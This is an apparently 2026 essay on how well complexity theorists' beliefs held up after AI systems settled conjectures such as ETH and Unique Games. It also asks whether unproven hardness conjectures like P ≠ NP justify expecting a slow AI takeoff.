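Some results can't go in the table because nobody seems to have recorded what people expected. On 24 November OpenAI proved that computing a Fourier transform of $N$ numbers takes $N(\log N)^{1/2+o(1)}$ linear gates, which is both an upper and a lower bound. The standard method, from the 1960s, takes about $N\log N$. Anybody who thought the standard method was optimal overestimated the problem's hardness, but Aaronson doesn't say how many people did.

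Three of the five shared beliefs turned out to be wrong. A theorist who had put 90% on each would have an average squared error of 0.49 (three errors at 0.81 and two successes at 0.01), almost twice the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If 90% had been the right level of confidence and the questions were independent, three or more errors would happen less than 1% of the time. At 70%, they would happen about 16% of the time. If the five questions were a fair sample, the outcomes would therefore be hard to reconcile with 90% confidence but not with 70%. The questions are not a fair sample, for reasons given below, and "widely believed" may never have meant 90%.

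### Right about the answer, wrong about the date

A theorist can predict the answer correctly and still be badly wrong about when a proof will appear. In January 2026 Gasarch thought the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years to resolve, and OpenAI released a proof nine months later. Gasarch says he could call this a success, since he had in effect predicted a proof by 2046, but that he was "right literally but wrong really".

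His forecast is hard to score because it doesn't give a probability for earlier dates. Read as a range, it gives a proof in 2026 no chance. A more generous reading is that the conjecture had the same chance of being resolved each year and even odds of staying open for 15 years, which implies a chance of about 4.5% a year, or 3.4% for the nine months.

Gasarch had the same experience with van der Waerden numbers. If $W$ is large enough, any colouring of the numbers from 1 to $W$ with $r$ colours must contain $k$ evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The smallest such $W$ is the van der Waerden number. For a long time the best lower bound was roughly $r^{k-1}$, until OpenAI proved one that grows faster than any exponential in $k$. "I am not surprised at the result," Gasarch wrote. "I am surprised that the result has been proved."

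Gasarch also guessed wrongly how a result had been proved. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that at least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart have different colours. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised this lower bound to six, he assumed it had found a bigger network, but it had used a completely different argument.

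Earlier timing errors mostly came from expecting results too soon. Many respondents to Gasarch's 2002 poll expected P versus NP to be resolved sooner than it was. The forecasts that failed in 2026 were based on research continuing at its old pace, but it suddenly became much faster. Fortnow's 2016 prediction in Computational Complexity that computer scientists would probably not disprove SETH or Unique Games "in the near future" held for more than ten years. People who expected slow progress were right until October 2026, and nothing in their record indicated that the pace would change.

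The lower bound on ω surprised even Aaronson, who had doubted that ω = 2. He had never expected that proving any bound above 2 would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### What ETH's failure implies for P = NP

Probabilities can also be wrong because they don't fit together, and nobody has to wait for an answer to check that. If P = NP, then ETH is false. So the chance that P = NP and ETH is false is simply the chance that P = NP, and the usual rule for conditional probability gives

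$$\Pr(\mathrm{P}=\mathrm{NP}\mid \text{ETH false})=\frac{\Pr(\mathrm{P}=\mathrm{NP})}{\Pr(\text{ETH false})}.$$

Someone who learns only that ETH is false should divide their probability for P = NP by the probability they had given to ETH being false. The surer they were of ETH, the more their belief in P = NP should grow.

| Earlier probability of P = NP | If ETH was at 40% | If ETH was at 70% | If ETH was at 90% |
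|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% | Incoherent |

The last cell has no answer because somebody who gives P = NP a 20% chance can't give ETH more than 80%.

Aaronson is the only prominent theorist on record with probabilities for P ≠ NP from before and after the refutation of ETH. He wrote on 24 November that the refutation had lowered his probability from 97% to 95%, so his probability for P = NP rose from 3% to 5%. If he was following the formula, he must have given ETH a 60% chance of being false before the refutation, since $0.03/0.05=0.6$.

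This is surprisingly low, because in 2014 he had concluded from the near misses between algorithms and hardness results that 3-SAT probably does need exponential time. Rounding could explain some of the gap. If his 3% stood for anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, and his 5% for anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, his implied probability for ETH is between 22% and 55%, and the top of that range is just consistent with a very weak "probably". Had he been 80% sure of ETH, the formula would have given 15% for P = NP, and so 85% for P ≠ NP.

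Williams's table implies a much larger shift. With 20% for P = NP and 70% for ETH, the formula gives $0.2/0.3$, or 67%, so P = NP would then be the more likely answer. This doesn't depend much on the unconfirmed figure for ETH, because anything from 60% to 80% gives at least 50%. He explained his belief in P ≠ NP and his doubts about SETH separately, and it is easy to write down two probabilities that each look sensible without noticing what they imply together.

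The refutations of the 3SUM and APSP conjectures have no such effect, since P = NP doesn't imply that either one is false. They matter to P versus NP only as further examples of theorists underestimating algorithms.

### One barely subexponential algorithm

A good reply to this calculation is that theorists learned more than the fact that ETH is false. They saw a particular algorithm that is only just faster than exponential, and they still haven't seen a polynomial one. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's result "doesn't get close to achieving" the speed needed to beat exponential time on every NP problem. Szeider showed that on any input a computer could store, OpenAI's algorithm just tries every assignment.

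If finding this algorithm was $r$ times as likely under P = NP as under P ≠ NP, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on P = NP by $r$.

The formula above applies in full if the discovery was certain under P = NP and only the truth of ETH could have prevented it under P ≠ NP. For somebody who gives P = NP a 3% chance and ETH an 80% chance, $r$ is then about 5.7. At the other extreme, the algorithm might depend on facts about satisfiability that have nothing to do with whether P = NP. Then $r$ is 1, and the probability of P = NP stays at 3%.

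Aaronson's move from 3% to 5% corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.7. He could therefore have been 80% sure of ETH and still have been right to move only two points, if he thought the algorithm was mostly unrelated to P versus NP. Dias and Lima's proof that the basic method can't lead to a polynomial-time algorithm somewhat supports that view. The same factor would raise Williams's 20% to 30%, not 67%.

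The reply works better against some versions of P = NP than others. If a fast algorithm exists and somebody could find it, it is fair to ask why a search that refuted ETH turned up nothing better. But Knuth thinks that any polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability may be too complicated for anybody to find. In that case, the first refutation of ETH would probably look much like the one OpenAI found, so the failure to find a faster algorithm is only weak evidence against P = NP.

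Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% back to 96% in response to the proof of VP ≠ VNP. His odds went from 19 to 1 to 24 to 1, so he treated the proof as about 1.26 times as likely if P ≠ NP as if P = NP. That is consistent with his already having been almost certain of VP ≠ VNP. If he thought it was bound to be true given P ≠ NP, and 79% likely given P = NP, he would have put it at about 99% overall.

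### Aaronson and Fortnow after the results

Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026 that three of his beliefs had "not wavered even in this AI age": that P ≠ NP, that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine", and that he would be happy to be wrong about either. If P = NP, some algorithm could find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. That doesn't seem possible to him, but he adds that this isn't a proof.

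An unchanged belief can be coherent. If Fortnow had given P = NP a 0.1% chance and been 90% sure of ETH, he would only have to raise the chance of P = NP to 1% if ETH were refuted, and he would still be nearly certain that P ≠ NP. His 2018 reply to Williams suggests a starting figure of about 0.1%. If he had started at 1%, however, the same calculation would give 10%, and he would have to rely on the reply about barely subexponential algorithms. He hasn't published a probability for ETH, so nobody can check whether his belief is coherent.

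Two comments on his 2018 post, *NP is Hard*, read differently after the events of October. One commenter wrote that believing P = NP would take "more than a few falsified conjectures for specific problems". That is still a fair standard, and those events don't meet it. Another thought that anyone who doubts P ≠ NP should explain why some problems seem harder than others, and found "We just haven't found the algorithm yet" unconvincing. That explanation turned out to be right for the exact exponents in ETH, 3SUM and APSP.

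Aaronson is less sure than Fortnow that P ≠ NP, but far more hopeful that somebody will prove it. On 25 November, eight days before Fortnow's post, Aaronson wrote that he felt in his bones, for the first time, that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Fortnow compared using language models on the problem to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon.

A commenter named Patrick objected to Fortnow's second belief. He thought AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days. If so, being sure that AI won't settle P versus NP would be like being sure that people wouldn't settle it in hundreds of years. His example was the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. A few centuries ago somebody could have said that nobody would ever prove it, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually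 proved it, with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler stated it. Patrick was more willing to believe that existing AI systems won't settle P versus NP, though he wasn't entirely confident of that.

His argument depends on a forecast about AI that could be wrong, but he has identified a weak point in Fortnow's case. Fortnow expects no proof mainly because it would have to rule out infinitely many algorithms. Yet two companies produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, and those had to rule out infinitely many algebraic circuits. Ordinary computation may still be much harder to reason about than algebraic circuits, which is plausible but doesn't justify certainty about a whole lifetime. Aaronson's "not far" is too vague to test because it gives no date.

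### Settled conjectures are not a random sample

OpenAI's October release contained answers to 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried, which Fortnow stressed at the time was under 10%. Any error rate based on the settled conjectures comes from those answers and a few later results. The problems that AI systems can settle are unlikely to be typical of the rest.

Settled hardness conjectures probably make theorists look less accurate than they are, because a single algorithm can refute a false conjecture, while proving a true one usually takes a lower bound. Suppose that 90 out of 100 hardness conjectures are true, and that AI systems can settle 30% of the false ones but only 3% of the true ones. They would refute three and prove about three. Theorists would then have been wrong on about half of the settled conjectures, but on only 10% of all 100.

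The bias reverses for claims of easiness such as ω = 2, which an algorithm can prove but only a lower bound can refute.

The same reasoning can correct the count. Of the four events involving hardness conjectures, two were refutations (ETH with SETH, and 3SUM with APSP) and two were proofs (Unique Games and VP ≠ VNP). If a false conjecture is $k$ times as likely to be resolved as a true one, the odds that a typical hardness conjecture is false are 1 to $k$. The probability is then about 9% if $k=10$ and 50% if $k=1$. Nobody knows $k$, and even if somebody did, four events would be too few for a precise estimate.

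This also affects how to read Williams's score. He tends to expect that algorithms exist, and early answers favour people who do, because algorithms are easier to find than lower bounds. The right algorithm could confirm his doubts about SETH at any time, but only a proof of P ≠ NP would show that he had doubted that conjecture too much.

The bias may be getting smaller. Within two days in November, AI systems proved lower bounds for the permanent, matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform. If such proofs become as common as new algorithms, $k$ will move towards 1, and the conjectures settled after that will be a fairer test of theorists' beliefs.

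## How much weight should arguments about AI takeoff put on unproven hardness?

Hardness conjectures also come up in the debate about AI takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Some people expect a fast takeoff because AI systems that can do AI research could design better systems, which could design better ones in turn. Others reply that designing intelligence may be a computationally hard problem, so that each improvement takes far more computation than the last. P ≠ NP is probably true, but it is only one of several premises this reply depends on.

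### How hardness might slow a takeoff

In a well-known 2014 version of the argument, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam starts with chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, but nobody can exactly model molecules with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take about $N^2$ steps. If designing intelligence is also an $N^2$ problem, Naam argues, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only 19%, and the gains would level off at twice the first AI's intelligence.

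These figures follow if designing an AI of intelligence $I$ takes work proportional to $I^2$ and each generation has the same amount of time. A designer of intelligence $I$ can then produce a successor with intelligence proportional to $\sqrt I$. If the human team has intelligence 1 and the first AI has 2, the sequence is

$$1,\quad 2,\quad 2.83,\quad 3.36,\quad 3.67,\ \ldots$$

and it never reaches 4.

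The ceiling comes from the deadline. Suppose instead that the AI builds on its existing design and has no time limit. Near intelligence $I$, each further unit of intelligence takes work proportional to $I$. But an AI of intelligence $I$ also works at speed $I$, so its intelligence rises at a constant rate, without limit. If its computing power also grows in proportion to its intelligence, the rise is exponential. The same $N^2$ difficulty is therefore compatible with a ceiling, linear growth or exponential growth.

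Naam also cites as evidence companies such as Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. This feedback loop has helped computing power double regularly, but the doublings have not sped up.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had modelled the growth of intelligence as the effort that goes into improving a system, divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Benthall considered what happens if both rise:

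$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{aI+b}{cI+d}.$$

For large $I$ the right-hand side approaches $a/c$, so growth is only linear. Benthall also argued that a system can't improve its predictions much just by modifying itself, because exact calculations can't be made more accurate, hardware limits its speed, and new data must come from the outside world. These are real limits on an isolated system, but AI companies keep supplying new hardware and data. Benthall called the case "not a decisive argument", and a commenter on LessWrong complained that *Don't Fear the Reaper* is nevertheless subtitled as a refutation.

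A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, treats the speed of AI self-improvement as a question for complexity theory. Extra computing power brings diminishing gains in chess, and its author found it very plausible that the same is true of designing machines. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time $T$ it is roughly $T\log T$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

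Each of these three arguments assumes a growth rate, by analogy with chemistry or chess or on the grounds that easy discoveries come first, rather than deriving it from P ≠ NP or any other named conjecture. Such arguments also seem uncommon in recent debates. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 mechanisms proposed in debates about existential risk from AI. Only two speakers appealed to computational irreducibility, the idea that some systems can be predicted only by running them, and only one to "exponential friction" in self-improvement. Ten argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

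### Replies to the argument

The most detailed reply is Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which first fills in the argument's missing steps. In this fuller version, most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes. Even the best agent can therefore handle problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, so its rewards are only slightly greater and the long-term consequences are small. Gwern considers every one of these steps questionable or false.

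Small advantages can add up. A chess engine rated 3358 should score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. If it wins 94% of games, it wins 99.8% of five-game matches. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each extra neuron probably helped less than the one before, but together they still had an enormous effect on the world. AI systems can also run on more computers and make copies of themselves.

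Gwern also answers Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, who thought that computationally hard mathematics would always leave work for people. Chess and Go are hard in the same sense, yet computers play both better than any person. The mathematical results of 2026 are further evidence against Myhrvold's view. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that P ≠ NP would presumably limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

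*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and claims, too strongly, that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI*, a commenter pointed out that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. Sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests.

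More recent models of takeoff use growth rates rather than hardness conjectures. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses models in which an AI's capability $A$ grows at the rate $kA^r$. Growth is linear if $r=0$ and exponential if $r=1$. If $r$ is above 1, the model predicts infinite capability within a finite time, though Ord expects reality to depart from it before then. In one version, with a fixed amount of computing hardware,

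$$r = 1+\lambda-\beta,$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The difficulty that Naam worried about enters through $\beta$, and no theorem or conjecture about NP supplies its value.

Ord thinks the time needed for each round of improvement matters more. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades. Growth towards infinity would require this time to shrink rapidly to zero, which Ord considers very unlikely. Intelligence could also hit a ceiling set by hardware, training data or intractable prediction problems, but a ceiling far above human ability wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff.

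### Four premises

To get from a hardness conjecture to a slower takeoff, we need at least these four premises:

1. The conjecture is true.
2. The problem is hard at the sizes that occur in practice, and on typical inputs.
3. Approximate or heuristic answers are not good enough.
4. The tasks that drive AI progress include such problems.

The evidence from problems of practical size is mixed, but most of it weakens the argument. *Towards Solving NP-Complete and Other Hard Problems Efficiently in Practice* (2026) notes that modern solvers can handle some satisfiability problems with millions of variables. Gwern cites a planning problem with about 20 million variables that a program solved in 14.5 seconds. In Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), Fortnow writes that people now rarely meet a problem they can't solve unless they go looking for one.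 But standard solvers failed on Gasarch's grid-colouring problem, even though it was small.

Approximate answers are often good enough. According to Gwern, people have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Naam warned that an approximation might give a self-improving AI a wrong answer, and the proof of Unique Games shows that even good approximations can be NP-hard to find, but that hardness, too, applies only to the worst inputs. Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of a problem that had resisted decades of growth in computing power. Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity (2020) that DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted protein structures nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments.

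*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showing that training even a tiny neural network is hard in the worst case. For a network with two hidden units and one output unit, deciding whether any weights make it classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of weights, because they don't need perfect weights and their data are not a worst case. The paper itself concludes only that the existence of good weights doesn't guarantee that a training method will find them.

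Ord's examples of AI contributing to AI research include writing code, running experiments and finding better training methods. None of these requires solving every instance of an NP-complete problem exactly.

### Multiplying the probabilities

*The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (Hertling, 2014), a reply to Naam, compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. We can likewise multiply the probabilities of the four premises, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. In the table, 96% is Aaronson's figure for P ≠ NP, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

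| Attitude to the argument | P ≠ NP | Hard in practice | Approximation fails | AI progress includes it | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 96% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 43% |
| Even odds | 96% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| Unfavourable | 96% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 1% |

The result ranges from 1% to 43%, even though confidence in P ≠ NP is the same throughout. The next table starts from even odds and changes some of the premises.

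| What changes | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | 100% | 10% to 12.5% |
| Any one of the other premises | 10% | 90% | 2% to 22% |
| All three of the other premises | 10% | 90% | 0.1% to 70% |

Halving any factor in a product halves the result, so each factor's importance depends on how uncertain it is. Theorists disagree about whether P ≠ NP should get a probability of 80% or nearly 100%, but this hardly changes the result. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would raise the even-odds result only from 12% to 12.5%. The premise that approximate answers aren't good enough probably matters most, because it has the strongest evidence against it and so lowers the result the most.

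P ≠ NP isn't strictly necessary either. If P = NP but the fastest algorithm takes $n^{1000000}$ steps, every practical difficulty remains.

The product is the probability that this one argument works, not the probability of a slow takeoff. Takeoff could be slow because experiments take time or chips are scarce, whether or not NP problems are hard.

Breaking an argument into steps can also make it look too weak. Progress in AI depends on many tasks, and a single unavoidable bottleneck would be enough to slow it. Suppose there were ten essential tasks, each with an independent 12.5% chance of containing a problem that is hard in practice and has no adequate approximation. The chance of at least one bottleneck would then be about 74%. But the tasks are unlikely to be independent, and researchers can often do without a task that turns out to be too hard. For this reply to be convincing, someone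 would have to name a task that AI research can't avoid and show that it is hard at the relevant size.

### Do the refutations point to a fast takeoff?

One could also draw the opposite conclusion from 2026, that AI systems could improve themselves quickly by finding better algorithms. If several famous hardness conjectures were false, there may be a lot of room for such algorithms.

The refutations are weak evidence for this. On a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring constants. Szeider showed that, on any formula a computer could store, the algorithm that refuted ETH just tries every assignment. Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the work in training neural networks, and OpenAI proved that no arithmetic circuit for it can achieve an exponent below 9/4.

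Theoretical advances do sometimes become useful in practice. A commenter on Fortnow's 2020 post gave the example of linear programming, where the older simplex method works well in practice but can take exponential time on some inputs. Interior-point methods, which provably take polynomial time, now beat simplex on many large problems. The algorithms of 2026 could also become useful, but so far they haven't.

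The refutations are better evidence about the AI systems, which found algorithms that specialists had missed. That matters for takeoff because finding better methods is a large part of AI research. The systems' success would matter just as much if they had only proved conjectures that everybody believed.

### Growth rates and real sizes

Whether a conjecture about growth rates is true doesn't determine how long a computer needs on a particular input. For $n = 100{,}000$, an exponential algorithm that takes $1.0001^n$ steps needs only about 22,000 steps, while a polynomial algorithm that takes $n^{10}$ steps needs $10^{50}$.

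ETH would not have settled such cases even if it had been true, because it left the size of the constant $c$ in $2^{cn}$ unspecified. If $c$ were $10^{-9}$, the lower bound for a formula with a billion variables would be two steps. People who used ETH to argue that real planning or design problems are intractable were therefore also assuming that $c$ was not too small, usually based on experience with existing algorithms. That experience is still relevant after the refutation, because the new algorithm is no faster on those problems.

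Ord has a similar worry about mathematical models of takeoff, which classify growth by what happens as capability or time goes to infinity. A real process may stop following the model long before then. Ord points out that the usual analysis of algorithms would also lose its meaning if inputs could be no larger than the observable universe, yet it is very useful. That is a reasonable defence of using growth rates as a guide, but not as a bound on what any particular machine can do.

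### What failed searches show

Failure to find a faster algorithm is the usual evidence for a hardness conjecture, but how much it shows depends on how good the search was. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a faster algorithm exists, and let $d$ be the chance that the searchers would find it if it did. If they fail, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

For example, if both $p$ and $d$ are 50%, people's failure to find an algorithm lowers the probability that one exists from 50% to 33%. Suppose a stronger searcher would find 90% of the algorithms that people miss. It would then have a 30% chance of finding one, and if it also failed, the probability that one exists would drop to about 5%.

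The history of 3SUM shows how much searchers can differ. On 10 August 2026, *Beat $n^2(\log\log n)^{O(1)}/\log^2 n$ for 3SUM*, a page from a list of open problems, gave the record for whole numbers, set in 2008, as about $n^2(\log\log n)^2/\log^2 n$ steps. Eight weeks later, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published Claude's algorithm, which lowered the exponent of $n$.

Cook reports that Mazor and Pass refuted ETH in only 18 pages. People's earlier failure to refute it was therefore poor evidence that no short refutation existed. This doesn't mean they should have found one decades ago, since a short proof is easier to find once somebody has shown that the result is true.

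This is a particular problem for arguments about takeoff, because they concern AI systems that are better than people at research. Decades of failure to find an algorithm can show that people are unlikely to find one, but they show much less about what such a system would find.

Failed AI attempts now count as evidence too. AI systems have settled hundreds of open problems, but they have neither proved P ≠ NP nor found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. Suppose someone gives P = NP a 5% chance, and thinks AI would have had a 50% chance of finding the algorithm by now if P = NP and a 5% chance of finding a proof by now if P ≠ NP. AI's failure to do either should lower their probability for P = NP to about 2.7%. If they instead think the chance of success was 5% in both cases, their probability stays at 5%.

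It is hard to say which figures are right. Aaronson inferred that OpenAI's model had attempted P versus NP, but his inference doesn't show how much effort went into the attempt. If the algorithm is as complicated as Knuth suspects, even a very strong searcher would probably miss it. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity in November 2026 that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. He still thought that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. The failures so far fit that view, but they cover only a short period, and AI systems are still improving.

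### Optiland

In his 2020 post, Fortnow added a world called Optiland to the five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo had described in 1995. Optiland has most of the benefits of P = NP without the main drawback, the end of secure encryption. In Impagliazzo's Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds, so computers can solve NP problems quickly. In Cryptomania, some problems are so reliably hard that strangers can exchange secret messages over open channels. The three worlds in between have hard problems that are less useful for cryptography. According to complexity theory, Algorithmica and Cryptomania can't both be true.

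Fortnow thought people were heading for a "de facto best of both worlds", with many of the benefits of P = NP and cryptography that still worked. If P = NP, computers could learn by finding the smallest program that fits the data, which would make vision, translation and weather forecasting much better. By 2020, phones could already recognize faces and translate speech, and weather forecasts had improved far more than he would have expected 12 years earlier. Researchers had also computed the shortest route through nearly 50,000 British pubs. Yet attackers rarely got into computer systems by breaking the cryptography.

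In 2022, Fortnow still saw obstacles: machine learning was bad at simple arithmetic, and AI systems were a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and checking them. In his November 2026 post, he admitted that he had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years.

Fortnow also recalled an old joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven problems with a $1 million prize for each. Theorists said that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because the algorithm could solve the other six. AI systems have since solved two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, without such an algorithm. Fortnow asked what P = NP would allow people to do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

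Optiland is good evidence against the premises about practical hardness and approximation. Anyone who assumed in 2000 that computers could do these things only if P = NP would have been wrong about nearly all of them, though P ≠ NP may still be true. However, Fortnow chose successes as his examples, and a fast algorithm for every NP problem would achieve more than they do. He wrote in Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he would prefer a world where P = NP with an efficient algorithm, because it would speed up work on problems such as curing diseases. Gasarch replied that civilization would first have to get through a period of broken encryption, and he had doubts about whether it would.

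### Where hardness does carry weight

Encryption is the one benefit of hardness that Optiland keeps, and the same four premises explain why. In the comments on the 2020 post, readers discussed why factoring seems harder in practice than the travelling salesman problem. A route that is 1% too long is still useful, but nearly factoring a number is no help. People who generate encryption keys also deliberately multiply two large primes to make the result hard to factor, whereas nobody chose the locations of England's pubs to make the shortest route between them hard to find.

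| Premise | AI progress | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Hard at real sizes | Depends on the task | Designers choose keys large enough |
| Hard on typical inputs | Often false | Designers choose hard inputs |
| Approximation fails | Often false | A nearly correct key is useless |
| Somebody has to solve the problem | Nobody has shown this | True for an attacker with no other way in |

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that worst cases matter more for AI safety when a system is highly capable, because a powerful optimizer may seek them out. That is a fair reason to use worst-case analysis when designing safeguards. It doesn't help the argument about takeoff, because an AI system trying to improve itself has no opponent choosing the hardest version of each task.

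So we can reasonably predict that even a very capable AI won't be able to calculate a well-chosen secret key. But this prediction relies on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP: that no feasible attack exists on a particular scheme at a particular key size. The attack on HAWK in July 2026 showed that such an assumption can fail.

Hardness also protects a system only against attacks on the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency has used instead, such as intercepting computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapping cables, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs. An AI could use many of these methods too. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

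### Rules for using hardness as a premise

Anyone who uses hardness in an argument about AI should name the conjecture they rely on. Fortnow's 2016 post in Computational Complexity listed SETH, Unique Games, and the circuit lower bounds needed to remove randomness from algorithms. SETH has since turned out to be false and Unique Games true, while the circuit lower bounds are still open. An argument that appeals only to "computational complexity" could depend on any of them.

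An argument should also make clear how strong a conjecture it relies on. If it requires a problem to take exponential time, P ≠ NP is not enough, and it needs something closer to the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture that is also unproven. If a weaker conjecture is enough, it is safer to use that one and give a probability for it.

Finally, the argument should include the size of the problem, the kind of inputs and the required accuracy. "AI can't plan well because planning is NP-hard" includes none of these. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication is a much better premise because it is a proven minimum on the number of multiplications and divisions needed to multiply matrices of any size exactly, at least for arithmetic circuits.
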